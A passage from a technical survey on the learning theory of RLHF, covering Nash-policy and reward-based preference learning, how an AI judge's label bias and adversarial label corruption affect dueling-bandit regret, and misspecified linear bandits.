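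In online training, the target changes as the sampling policy changes. In the three-person cycle, if the policy produces y₁ 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the fitted rewards are 0 for y₁, −0.48 for y₂ and 0.48 for y₃, so training pushes the policy towards y₃. If the policy then produces y₃ 80% of the time, a fit to the new comparisons ranks y₂ first, and after a further shift towards y₂, it ranks y₁ first. Keeping old comparisons in the dataset slows these shifts, but the fit still depends on which pairs the learner chose. The learner then has no fixed π_J to approach, and the regret theorems for rewards do not apply.

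### A policy that no rival beats

The general preference model does not assume a reward function. It allows any probabilities P(a ≻ a′ | x) that response a beats a′ on prompt x, as long as P(a ≻ a′ | x) + P(a′ ≻ a | x) = 1. The win rate of policy π against policy π′, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of these probabilities over prompts and the responses the two policies produce.

Without a reward function, a natural target for the learner is the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response more than half the time. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against it. A cycle has no Condorcet winner, but there is always a randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the three-person cycle, this policy produces each response a third of the time. RLHF researchers call it the Nash policy because two players who both use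 it are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching. In dueling bandits it is called the von Neumann winner, and social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, a connection that *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) notes.

According to *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), when a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only von Neumann winner. The paper also gives a reason to prefer the von Neumann winner to the Borda winner, which is the response that most often beats a randomly chosen one. Adding identical copies of a response can change the Borda winner but not the von Neumann winner. A Bradley-Terry model fit to uniformly sampled pairs has the same weakness as the Borda winner, because it ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly chosen one.

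The KL-regularized version is a game with the payoff

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/η + KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)/η.

The first player maximizes J and the second minimizes it. In the game's unique equilibrium, both play the same policy π\*, a Gibbs policy whose reward is the win rate P(a ≻ π\*). Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that, by symmetry, the value of the game is one half. The gap of a policy π is how far J(π, π′) falls below one half for the rival π′ that does best against π. Nash regret is the sum of the gaps of the policies played over T rounds.

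Wu and colleagues proved the first logarithmic bound on Nash regret. Their greedy algorithm works as before, except that it estimates a preference function instead of a reward and plays the Nash policy for that estimate. Its Nash regret is of order e^η · d · log(N T), where N and d now refer to candidate preference functions. The bound still requires realizability, which here means that the class must contain the true preference function. That function may be cyclic.

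The factor e^η is again a serious problem. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model with η between 400 and 1,600, and e^400 is about 10¹⁷³. They also give an algorithm whose regret avoids this factor and is of order η · d · log(N T), but it has to solve minimax problems exactly, which is impractical for a language model. Simpler methods that update the policy directly can explore too little. For one such method, INPO, they construct a problem where the gap stays above a constant until the number of comparisons reaches the order of e^(η/4). With η = 100 and one comparison per round, their theorem implies that the gap stays above that constant for about 1.8 billion rounds with 90% probability.

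Learning is harder here than with a reward function, where the learner has to match one fixed optimum. A Nash learner has to hold up against the best rival to its current policy. That rival changes as the policy changes, and it may favor responses the learner has hardly sampled.

### From the judge's win rates to people's

Let P_J and P_H be the judge's and people's preference probabilities, which differ by at most δ on any pair. Suppose that a policy π wins at least 1/2 − ν of comparisons against every rival by the judge's standard. A win rate is an average over pairs, and changing the standard moves each term by at most δ. Hence, for every rival π′,

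P_H(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − ν − δ.

The same holds with the KL penalty, because both games have the same penalty terms. Summed over T rounds, Nash regret measured by people's preferences exceeds Nash regret measured by the judge's preferences by at most δT.

This argument does not invert the logistic function, so the factor 1/κ never appears. The reward-based conversion allowed a permanent loss of up to δ/κ per round. If δ is 0.01 and rewards can differ by 5, that is about 1.5 reward points, while the win-rate bound allows a loss of one percentage point. The two losses are in different units, but only the win-rate bound stays useful as the reward range grows.

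A stronger penalty improves the bound, much as it did for rewards. The proof uses two lemmas from Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*. The first is the earlier KL identity with a fixed opponent: a policy's shortfall from the best response is its KL divergence from that response, divided by η. Let π_J now be the Nash policy of the judge's game. By people's standard its payoff against itself is exactly one half, so its gap is KL(π_J ‖ b_H)/η, where b_H is the best response to π_J in the people's game. Both policies have the Gibbs form:

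- π_J is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(η · P_J(a ≻ π_J)).
- b_H is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(η · P_H(a ≻ π_J)).

The exponents differ by at most ηδ. By the second lemma, the KL divergence is then at most half the square of that difference, which gives

gap of π_J by people's standard ≤ ηδ²/2.

This is smaller than δ when ηδ < 2. With η = 50 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.0025. For a policy whose gap is ν in the judge's regularized game, the argument from the reward case still holds with win rates against π as the rewards, and it gives the bound (√ν + δ√(η/2))².

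Some loss is again unavoidable. In the earlier example of an indifferent judge, suppose people prefer one of the two responses with probability 1/2 + δ. Without a KL penalty, a learner that plays both equally often loses δ/2 against the response people prefer, and no learner can guarantee less. The linear bound is therefore at most twice the smallest loss any learner can guarantee.

These bounds require the judge to be within δ on every pair, including pairs with responses that only a rival would produce. Some learning bounds also still depend on κ. For preferences that pass through a logistic function but can be cyclic, Lee and colleagues' regret bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of 1/κ.

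### What a win rate leaves out

Using win rates avoids 1/κ, but they don't measure how much better one response is than another. A policy that gives the best answer 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time wins 49.5% of comparisons against a rival that always gives the best answer. Its gap without the penalty is 0.005, whether the disastrous answer is 10 reward points worse or 1,000.

Maximizing win rate and maximizing expected reward are different goals, even when a Bradley-Terry reward exists. Munos and colleagues use three responses with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that produce the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy that mixes only the first two has the highest expected reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always producing the third. But the third response beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. They note that a KL penalty can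 have a similar effect to this restriction.

Strength of preference matters most when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people have rewards (1, 0) for two answers and the other 20% have rewards (0, 10). The first answer wins 58% of comparisons, so the Nash policy without a penalty always gives it, even though its average reward is 0.8, compared with 2 for the second answer. A single reward fitted to the pooled labels would also rank the first answer higher.

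*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits how much average utility the KL-regularized Nash policy can lose. Apart from sampling error, the policy achieves at least a fraction (2/B) · (1 − e^(−B))/(1 + e^(−B)) of the highest average utility among policies no further from the reference policy, where B is the largest reward difference for any one person. This fraction is 92% for B = 1 but only 20% for B = 10, so the reward range matters again when policies are judged by average utility.

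A small δ can also change which response is the Condorcet winner. If people prefer a to b 50.5% of the time and the judge prefers it 49.5% of the time, δ is only 0.01, but the winner is a for people and b for the judge. With η = 400 and equal reference probabilities, the people's Nash policy produces a with probability 0.88, and the judge's produces it with probability 0.12. The judge's policy still has a gap of only 0.004 when measured by people's preferences. Such a small gap is reasonable if people are nearly indifferent, but not if the near-tie comes from two groups with strong and opposite views.

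### The case for each formulation

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model can express any pattern in the labels and depends much less on the sampling policy than a reward model does, and that Nash policies treat diverse populations better. In one of their examples, three groups have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy produces the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. Maximizing a fitted reward selects a single response, and a slight change in group sizes can change which one.

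This last contrast is sharpest without a KL penalty. With uniform sampling, the fitted rewards in the example are only about 0.013 apart, so at η = 2 the reward-based policy also produces each response about a third of the time. At η = 50 it produces them 56%, 15% and 29% of the time. Munos and colleagues also qualify the claim about sampling by noting that a model trained on finite data is more accurate where it has more data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives this uneven accuracy as a main reason for the KL penalty.

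The main arguments for using a reward are its simplicity and longer record. Wu and colleagues, who work on both formulations, describe Bradley-Terry as the basis of many empirical successes and call the understanding of general preference models preliminary. With a reward, the learner maximizes one objective and does not have to compute an equilibrium. The bound is also in units of reward, which a developer needs if the main worry is rare, very bad answers. Debiased identity preference optimization, a method for correcting a judge with human labels, also avoids Bradley-Terry.

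Experiments do not settle the matter. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced INPO, reports a score of 41.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 when a pairwise preference model supplies the labels, and 35.4 when a Bradley-Terry reward model does, both without the KL penalty. The two oracles are different models, so the pairwise model may simply be more accurate. Nan and colleagues found that their Nash method won 58% of its comparisons on a version of the same benchmark, while XPO, a reward-based method, won 47%. But the training labels for both methods came from a reward model, whose preferences cannot be cyclic, so the advantage must have come from something other than handling cycles.

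## How much do dueling-bandit algorithms lose when some labels are wrong?

A fixed bias causes some loss in every round, but other labeling errors eventually stop. Bandit theorists model both with a corruption budget, which limits the total wrong feedback but not when it arrives. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced this model for ordinary bandits, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. Its regret bound grows linearly with the budget, and it includes a proof that the regret of any algorithm that is optimal on clean feedback must grow at least that fast.

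These theorems measure regret by the true preferences, regardless of the labels. If the true preferences are people's and a judge supplies the labels, the theorems bound human regret without first bounding judge regret. None of the results below includes a KL penalty.

### How few flips it takes

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, consider K responses and no prompts. One response, the Condorcet winner, beats each rival i with probability 1/2 + Δ_i, and the regret in a round is the sum of the gaps Δ of the two responses the learner compares. Each round starts with a random outcome for every possible comparison. An adversary then reverses some of these outcomes, and the learner picks a pair and sees its outcome. The budget C is the number of reversals.

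Four standard algorithms fail even when an adversary can reverse very few comparisons. Suppose one response beats another 60% of the time, so that Δ = 0.1. Whenever the better response wins, the adversary reverses the result with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ), which is one third here. The better response then appears to win only 40% of the time, as if the two had swapped places. The attack needs to last only about log T/Δ² comparisons, where T is the number of rounds. By then, two of the algorithms have permanently discarded the better response, and the other two hardly ever try it again. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, the attack takes about 1,400 comparisons and 280 flips. The learner then loses 0.2 in nearly every remaining round, or about 200,000 in total.

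A better algorithm can reduce this loss but not remove it. Suppose the first response is better and the adversary stops after C flips, which takes about C/(2Δ) rounds. Until then, the labels look just like unflipped labels from a world where the second response is better, so the learner can't tell the two worlds apart. Any response it plays is wrong in one of them, so its regrets in the two worlds add up to about C, and one is at least about C/2.

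The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues propose never discards a response. It compares a current favorite with randomly drawn challengers, drawing a challenger less often the further behind it seems to be. It also splits the run into epochs of increasing length and estimates the gaps only from the latest epoch, which limits how long an early attack can distort them. Corruption adds a term of order K²C/Δ_min to the regret, where Δ_min is the smallest gap and C counts only flips in comparisons with the Condorcet winner. The algorithm doesn't need C as an input.

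Saha and Gaillard reduced the K²C/Δ_min term to 2C with a much simpler method. They run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, each of which picks one response of the pair and incurs a loss when the other copy's response wins. The ordinary algorithm's guarantee for losses partly chosen by an adversary carries over to this setting. With ten responses, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, their bound on expected regret is about 6,100 on clean labels and 8,100 with 1,000 flips. With the same 1,000 flips, K²C/Δ_min is a million, which is five times the largest regret any learner could have.

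They also ran simulations in which they flipped 20% or 40% of all labels at random. At 20%, the 2C term alone allows a loss of 0.4 per round, about what a learner would lose by always playing the worst response in the harder of their two test problems. Every algorithm did worse as the share of flipped labels rose, but theirs still had the lowest regret and tended to converge fastest.

The bound is so pessimistic here because random flips don't favor either response. If each label flips with probability 0.2, a win rate of 1/2 + Δ becomes 1/2 + 0.6Δ. The learner can still find the best response, but it needs about three times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many if 40% of labels flip. With a KL penalty, random flips do lasting harm, because the learner must learn the size of the reward difference as well as the order. When 20% of labels are flipped, a response that leads by one reward point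 seems to lead by only 0.57, so the learned policy stays too close to the reference policy.

### Limiting the effect of each flip

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow for prompts and a large number of responses. They assume a linear reward, r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of d known features. The link function σ doesn't have to be logistic, but its slope must be at least κ. Their adversary is stronger because it sees the chosen pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip it.

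Flips do the most damage where the learner has little data. A thousandth comparison of a familiar kind barely changes the estimate, while a first comparison of a new kind can change it a lot. Their algorithm, RCDB, therefore gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons. Let φᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. The uncertainty of the comparison is

uᵢ = √(φᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ φᵢ), with Vᵢ = λI + κ · Σ wⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ, summed over earlier comparisons j,

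and its weight is wᵢ = min(1, α/uᵢ). With α = 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 1 has a weight of 0.1, and one whose uncertainty is 0.1 or less counts in full. The estimate of θ solves

λθ + Σ wᵢ · (σ(θ · φᵢ) − oᵢ) · φᵢ = 0,

where oᵢ is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise.

A flip changes oᵢ by one, which adds or removes the vector wᵢφᵢ in this equation. That vector has length at most wᵢuᵢ ≤ α in the norm that the proof uses to measure estimation error, so C flips can shift the estimate by at most αC. Ordinary label noise already shifts it by about √(d/κ). Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ) to make the two shifts equal, so the adversary can at most roughly double the error. Without the weights, the learner would have to allow for an error proportional to C in every round, and the regret bound would contain a term of order C√T.

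The price is that the learner learns more slowly from the comparisons it down-weights. Regret in each round is at most the error allowance times twice the uncertainty. Rounds with full weight contribute order d√T/κ, as they would without an adversary. In the other rounds, uᵢ equals wᵢuᵢ²/α, and the sum of wᵢuᵢ² over the whole run is only about d/κ, up to logarithms. These rounds contribute order dC/κ, so that in total

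regret = O(d√T/κ + dC/κ), up to logarithms.

No algorithm can do better in general. Di and colleagues show this for the corruption term with an example of d responses, one of which is better than the rest. Whenever the learner compares the best response with another, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss, until it has done so C times. After Cd/4 rounds, at least half of the responses have been in fewer than C comparisons. If the best response is among them, all its labels were coin tosses, so the learner has no information about it. With 20 responses and C = 100, Cd/4 is 500 rounds.

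This lower bound uses a link function whose slope is κ even when the two responses are equally good. The logistic function is steeper for such pairs, which lets a refined version of RCDB remove the 1/κ factor from the √T term. The factor remains in the corruption term because the adversary can wait for a comparison between responses with very different rewards, where the slope is smallest. If rewards can differ by up to 5, the corruption term is about 380 · d · C, so each flipped label adds hundreds of reward points to the bound.

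RCDB also needs to know C, or an upper limit on it, in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if the adversary exceeds that limit. A limit of about √T leaves the order of the regret bound unchanged, but covers only about 1,000 flips in a million rounds, or 0.1% of the labels. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof, for bandits with numerical rewards, that no algorithm facing such a strong adversary can be near-optimal on clean feedback and also keep regret sublinear when C exceeds the order of √T.

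### More sources reduce noise but not shared bias

One remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several per comparison. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyze a learner that gets M labels for each comparison, from different annotators, judges or both. In each of T rounds, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal oracle would prefer the new response with probability p\*, while source m prefers it with probability p_m. The error |p_m − p\*| can depend on the pair and on everything that happened before, but each source's errors add up to at most ω over the run. Regret is the shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the ideal oracle, so it is at most 1 per round.

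With T rounds and M feedback sources, the algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and factors for the complexity of the reward class. For 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, this expression equals 150 with one source, 100 with four and 60 with a hundred. Adding sources shrinks only the first term, so it helps little once √(T/M) is well below ω.

For tasks with several steps and an unknown environment, the bound has another term that grows like √T and does not depend on M. All M labels in a round compare the same pair of attempts, so extra labels give the learner no more information about how the environment responds. The term is absent when a language model answers a single prompt, because adding a word changes the text in a known way.

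A lower bound of order max(√(T/M), ω) matches this result. The ω term comes from a case where every source labels by coin toss. Suppose one of two responses beats the reference 55% of the time and the other beats it 50% of the time. The sources are in error only when the learner plays the better response, and then by 0.05, so ω is at most 500 over 10,000 rounds. However many sources there are, their labels contain no information about which response is better. If each response is equally likely to be the better one, the learner plays the worse one half the time on average and has an expected regret of 250.

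Averaging M independent labels divides the variance of the noise by M. But the systematic error of the average is the average of the sources' systematic errors, and these cancel only if they have different signs. Suppose people are indifferent between a long and a short answer, and nine judges each prefer the long one 60% of the time. The standard deviation of the average label is 0.16, compared with 0.49 for a single label, but its mean is still 0.6 instead of 0.5. The errors would cancel if equal numbers of judges favored long and short answers to the same degree. The theorem has to hold for every set of sources within the budget, so it cannot rely on errors canceling.

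### What happens when the learner pools labels as if they were unbiased

A corruption term as small as ω requires a learner designed for wrong labels. Shi, Liang and colleagues also consider a simpler learner, which pools all the labels, fits them by ordinary least squares and adds an optimism bonus sized for random noise alone. They argue that errors within the budget can cost this learner about ω√T, up to the maximum of T. With T = 10,000 and ω = 10, that is 1,000 instead of about 110. The argument has four steps:

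1. Simplify the problem to a single step with linear rewards, and let the preference probability be 1/2 plus the reward difference. Each label minus 1/2 is then a noisy measurement of the reward difference, plus the source's error. This is an ordinary linear bandit with corrupted rewards.
2. Give all sources the same error in every round. Averaging their labels reduces the noise but leaves the error, so the budget is still ω.
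3. In a corrupted linear bandit, a budget of ω can cost an optimistic learner without weights about ω√T.
4. Win rate and reward differ only by a constant here, so the preference learner suffers the same loss.

Step 3 is crucial, but Shi, Liang and colleagues cite earlier work for it instead of proving it. It is easy to check in a simple case using the attack that Agarwal and colleagues describe. Suppose one response beats the reference 60% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time, but all sources prefer the better response only 40% of the time. An optimistic learner keeps trying the better response until its bonus no longer makes up for its low observed win rate. After n tries, the bonus is about √(log T/(Mn)). With ten sources and a million rounds, it falls below 0.1 after about 140 tries. The sources were off by 0.2 on each try, so ω is about 28.

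Even if the sources are perfectly accurate from then on, the learner no longer plays the better response, so it never sees the labels that would correct its estimate. It loses 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 in total. That exceeds both ω√T, which is 28,000, and √(T/M) + ω, which is about 340.

With only one source, the same attack takes about 1,400 tries and a budget of 280. Extra labels reduce the budget the attack needs, because they shrink the bonus and the learner stops exploring sooner. The algorithm of Shi, Liang and colleagues avoids this with a bonus that accounts for ω and with weights much like those of RCDB. It too needs an upper limit on ω in advance. They suggest a default of √(T/M), which for one source and a million rounds allows an average error of 0.001 per comparison.

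### Turning probability errors into flips

Bounds in terms of C apply to a judge even though it doesn't flip anyone's labels, because one can simulate a judge by flipping human labels.

Randomly flipping some human labels can reproduce the distribution of a judge's labels. Suppose people prefer a to b with probability p_H, and the judge does so with a smaller probability p_J. If we change each human label of a to b with probability (p_H − p_J)/p_H and keep every label of b, the final label is a with probability p_J, and the chance of a flip is p_H − p_J. If p_J is larger than p_H, the roles of a and b are swapped. For example, if people prefer a 73% of the time and the judge 55%, we have to change about a quarter of the labels that favor a, or 18 in every 100 comparisons.

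The expected number of flips in a run is the sum of |p_J − p_H| over all comparisons, which is at most ω. The actual number is usually close to this. With ω = 100, it stays below 135 with probability at least 99%. An adversary must see the pair and the human label before it can make these flips, and RCDB's adversary sees both. RCDB's theorem therefore covers any judge, with C slightly larger than ω. In the theorems with K responses, C also counts flips in comparisons the learner never made, so the sum must include those pairs too.

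The number of flipped labels can greatly overstate the harm. If people prefer option a to option b 60% of the time and 20% of labels flip at random, a wins 56% of the comparisons. Flipping only 4% of the labels, all from a to b, would produce the same distribution. This also helps explain why Saha and Gaillard's simulated learner did so much better than the 2C term suggests.

### What the budget means for a biased judge

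If a judge is off by δ on every pair the learner compares, then ω = δT and all the bounds grow linearly with T. The lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this linear growth in the worst case. Sublinear regret requires the average error per comparison to tend to zero. The table compares four error patterns for a single source. Its last two columns give (√T + ω)/T, which is the average regret per round up to constants.

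| Judge's error in round t | ω, T = 10,000 | ω, T = 1,000,000 | Regret per round, T = 10,000 | Regret per round, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every round | 500 | 50,000 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 for the first 1,000 rounds, then 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.060 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5/√t | 99 | 999 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5/t | 4.9 | 7.2 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

After 10,000 rounds, the errors from the constant bias and from the early burst add up to the same total, so the bounds are the same. After a million rounds, the burst hardly matters, while the constant bias accounts for nearly all the regret. Errors that fade like 1/√t add about as much regret as ordinary learning does. A judge's errors might fade like this if its developers kept retraining it on trusted human labels.

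For a constant bias, the robust bounds are no better than the direct conversion from judge regret to human regret, and often worse. Suppose the judge's preferences fit a fixed reward in the learner's class, and the learner treats the judge's labels as correct. As before, switching from the judge's preferences to the human's changes any win rate by at most δ, so human regret exceeds judge regret by at most 2δT. When the reward is linear in d features, the corresponding term in the bound for Shi, Liang and colleagues' algorithm is of order dδT. With δ = 0.05, T = 10,000 and d = 10, the direct conversion gives 1,000, and the robust bound gives 5,000 before constants and logarithms. When regret is measured in reward, RCDB's term is dδT/κ and the direct conversion gives 2δT/κ. The robust bounds also have no counterpart to the quadratic bound ηε²/2, which depends on the KL penalty.

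Robust weighting does not correct a constant bias. RCDB gives unfamiliar comparisons less weight, regardless of their labels. If the judge's labels follow the same reward r_J on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons, the weighted estimate converges to r_J, just as the unweighted one does. For example, a judge that favors long answers will favor them in thousands of familiar comparisons, which all get full weight.

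The weights are useful when most labels are right but the wrong ones might do lasting damage. The clearest case is an attack on the first few hundred comparisons, which can ruin an unprotected learner for the rest of the run. The weights also help with sporadic annotator errors, though these are less harmful. They may or may not help with drift. Suppose a provider updates an accurate judge, and the new version is off by 0.05. If the update comes 2,000 rounds before the end of a run of 100,000, ω is 100, well within a limit of √T ≈ 316. If it comes halfway through, ω is 2,500, well above it. The direct conversion doesn't apply to either run, because the judge's labels no longer follow a single reward.

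The two approaches also make different assumptions about the learner's reward class. The direct conversion requires the class to contain r_J and allows r_H to be any reward within ε of r_J. RCDB's theorem requires the class to contain r_H and restricts the judge only through the budget, so it covers a judge with cyclic preferences. The bound is still linear in T if the judge's errors persist.

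## What if the learner's reward class cannot represent the true reward?

Learning can fail even if the labelers make only random errors, because the learner's class of reward functions may be too simple to contain the true reward. In that case, even the best function in the class has an error of up to ζ, the class misspecification, on some prompts and responses.

Bandit theorists have mostly studied this problem for linear rewards, with numerical feedback and no KL penalty. The true reward is then θ · φ(x, a), with d known features as before, plus an error between −ζ and ζ. The standard regret bound, up to logarithms, is

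Reg(T) = O(d√T + ζ√d · T).

The term d√T accounts for the regret from learning when the linear model is exact. The other term grows in proportion to T. With d = 100 and a class error of ζ = 0.02, it allows a loss of 0.2 in every round, ten times that error.

### Why errors grow by √d

Small errors on simple responses can add up on a complicated one. Suppose 100 simple responses have one feature each, and the true reward of each is 0.02 higher than the best linear model predicts. A learner that tries only these responses overestimates every coordinate of θ by 0.02. Another response combines all 100 features with a weight of 0.1 each, so its feature vector has length 1 like the others. The learner overestimates its reward by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, and may choose it only because of this error.

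The learner can keep the damage to about this level by choosing well which responses to try. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses a theorem on experimental design by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. Let G be the average of φφᵀ over the responses the learner tries. By the theorem, the learner can always divide its tries so that φᵀG⁻¹φ ≤ d for every response, including those it never tries. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the effect of the class error on any predicted reward to ζ√d.

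No algorithm can avoid the √d when there are very many responses. In d dimensions there is room for a huge number A of unit feature vectors that are nearly perpendicular, with inner products of at most √(8 log A/(d − 1)). Give one response a reward of ζ√((d − 1)/(8 log A)) and all others a reward of zero. A linear model that points at the good response predicts its reward exactly and is off by at most ζ everywhere else, so the class error is within the limit. But every response the learner tries returns zero until it happens on the good one, and the features give no hint where that is. From this example Lattimore and colleagues derive a regret of at least

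ζ · √((d − 1)/(8 log A)) · min(T, (A − 1)/2).

With a million responses, 4,096 features and ζ = 0.05, the good response has a reward of 0.30. After 100,000 rounds, the learner has tried at most a tenth of the responses, and its average regret is at least about 29,000.

The same paper shows that the problem gets abruptly harder when the learner needs more accuracy. With 1,000 features, trying about 7,700 well-chosen responses is always enough to find one whose reward is within 92ζ of the best. For some sets of features, finding one within 2ζ takes more than 10¹³ tries.

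Ordinary prediction does not amplify the misspecification error ζ. If a model is trained on n examples and tested on others from the same distribution, its mean squared error is about d/n + ζ². A bandit learner instead picks the response with the highest predicted reward, which may be where the model is most wrong.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) notes that the ζ√d · T term is unavoidable when the responses far outnumber the rounds, as they do for text. But the lower bound also requires features arranged so that the model learns nothing about the best response from the others, and real responses are probably more informative about each other than that. *Efficient and robust algorithms for adversarial linear contextual bandits* (Neu and Olkhovskaya, 2020) obtains the same ζ√d · T term even when an adversary changes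 the rewards from round to round.

With few responses, a learner can ignore the features and try each response many times. According to *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017), any algorithm with the optimal d√T regret on exactly linear problems must have regret proportional to T on some problem where a single response departs from the model. Such an algorithm relies on the features and rarely tries responses with low predicted reward, so it can miss the best response if the model underestimates it.

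### Learning without knowing ζ

A learner given ζ can explore more to allow for it. When the same responses are available in every round, the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues doesn't need ζ as an input. The problem is harder when the prompts change, and Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, fails badly.

In the example, θ = (½, −½). During the first half of the run, each prompt allows only one response, with features (ζ, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ζ) in even rounds. The linear model gives these responses rewards of ζ/2 and −ζ/2, but errors of size ζ reverse the signs, so LinUCB estimates θ as (−½, ½). In the second half, LinUCB chooses between a response with features (2, 1) and one whose features and reward are all zero. The first has a true reward of ½, but LinUCB predicts −½. However small ζ is, if the first half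 is long enough to shrink the exploration bonus, LinUCB picks the zero response every time. That response gives no information about θ, so LinUCB never corrects its estimate and loses ½ in each remaining round.

Lattimore and colleagues modify LinUCB to use a larger bonus, but computing that bonus requires ζ. Estimating ζ from data is difficult because it depends on the true rewards of responses the learner has never tried. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that does not need to know ζ in advance. The further a response's predicted reward falls below the best prediction, the less often the base algorithm plays it. The right amount of exploration depends on ζ, so the method runs several copies of the base algorithm, each tuned to a different value, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. Up to logarithmic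 factors, the regret is of order d√T + ζ_T√d · T.

Here ζ_T is the root mean square, over all rounds, of the largest error on any available response to that round's prompt, so it can be much smaller than ζ. If the class is off by 0.2 on 4% of prompts and exact on the rest, ζ is 0.2 but ζ_T is only 0.04. ζ_T also accounts for labels that an attacker corrupts in C rounds, if the attacker fixes the plan in advance. Foster and colleagues note that ζ_T is then at most √(C/T), which adds regret of about √(CT). With 100 corrupted rounds out of 10,000, the added regret is about 1,000, while algorithms designed for corruption typically add only about C, or 100.

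### A wrong model can still choose well

A misspecified model can still do well, even though worst-case regret has a linear term. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives a simple example with two responses whose true rewards are 20 and 3. The model has one parameter θ and predicts 3θ for the first response and θ for the second. The least-squares estimate of θ is between 3 and 6.7, depending on how often the learner has tried each response. Since the estimate is always positive, the model always correctly ranks the first response higher.

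If the two responses have rewards 20 and 18, the learner never chooses the worse response, even though the best model is off by 8.5 and the rewards differ by only 2. If the rewards are 18 and 20 instead, it chooses the worse response forever.

Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the best response first no matter how often the learner has tried each response. This is easy to check for a linear model with d parameters. Every least-squares fit is a weighted average of the fits that match the rewards of d responses exactly, so it is enough to check those. On robust problems, unmodified LinUCB and a greedy algorithm with occasional random exploration both have regret of order √T.

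Other results require the error to be small compared with the gap Δ between the best and second-best responses. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) puts the threshold at about Δ/√d. When the error is larger, some problems force regret proportional to T until there are more rounds than responses. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger errors on worse responses, up to a small multiple of how far each falls short of the best. Under this condition, only the error at the best response adds regret proportional to T.

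These results are less useful with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their order. For example, dividing the rewards 20 and 18 by 20 gives 1 and 0.9. If η = 2 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the optimal policy gives the first response 55% of the time. A learner that fits θ to its own data settles at 80%, because its model always assigns the first response three times the reward of the second. It loses 0.07 per round, compared with 0.0025 for the untrained reference policy, even though it ranks the responses correctly throughout.

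### Adding the KL penalty

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* extends the logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues to this situation. Like their KL-UCB, its algorithm MR-KL-UCB plays the Gibbs policy for a least-squares fit R̂ plus a bonus b, here cut off at 0 and 1. The main change is that the bonus now includes ζ:

b(x, a) = min(1, β · U(x, a) + ζ),

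where the width U measures how much the data leave the reward uncertain and β is a scaling factor.

The misspecification condition is pointwise: a single function in the class must be within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. The learner must also know ζ. If it doesn't, the paper suggests running copies for a range of values under a master algorithm, but it does not work out how this affects regret. The combined algorithm of Foster and colleagues has regret of order √T even when the model is exact, so a logarithmic bound might no longer hold when the copies are combined.

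The stated theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

Reg(T) = O(η · [d · log(NT/δ′) + Tζ²]),

where N is again the number of candidate rewards and d their eluder dimension. The proof has four steps:

1. By the Gibbs identity, the loss in round t is KL(π_t ‖ π_H)/η.
2. Let R† be the best function in the class. Since R̂ fits the data at least as well as R†, the squared differences between them, summed over past data, are at most of order log(NT/δ′) + Tζ². The logarithm comes from random noise. The term Tζ² is there because R† itself can miss by ζ in every round.
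3. This limits how far R̂ can be from R† on any response. Adding ζ covers the distance from R† to the true reward, so R̂ + b is at least as large as the true reward and exceeds it by at most 2b. As in the proof for KL-UCB, errors that all have the same sign allow the loss to be bounded under the policy actually played, by 4η · E[b²].
4. The square of the bonus is at most 2β²U² + 2ζ². Over T rounds, the ζ² part adds up to 2Tζ², and the eluder dimension is supposed to control the sum of the squared widths.

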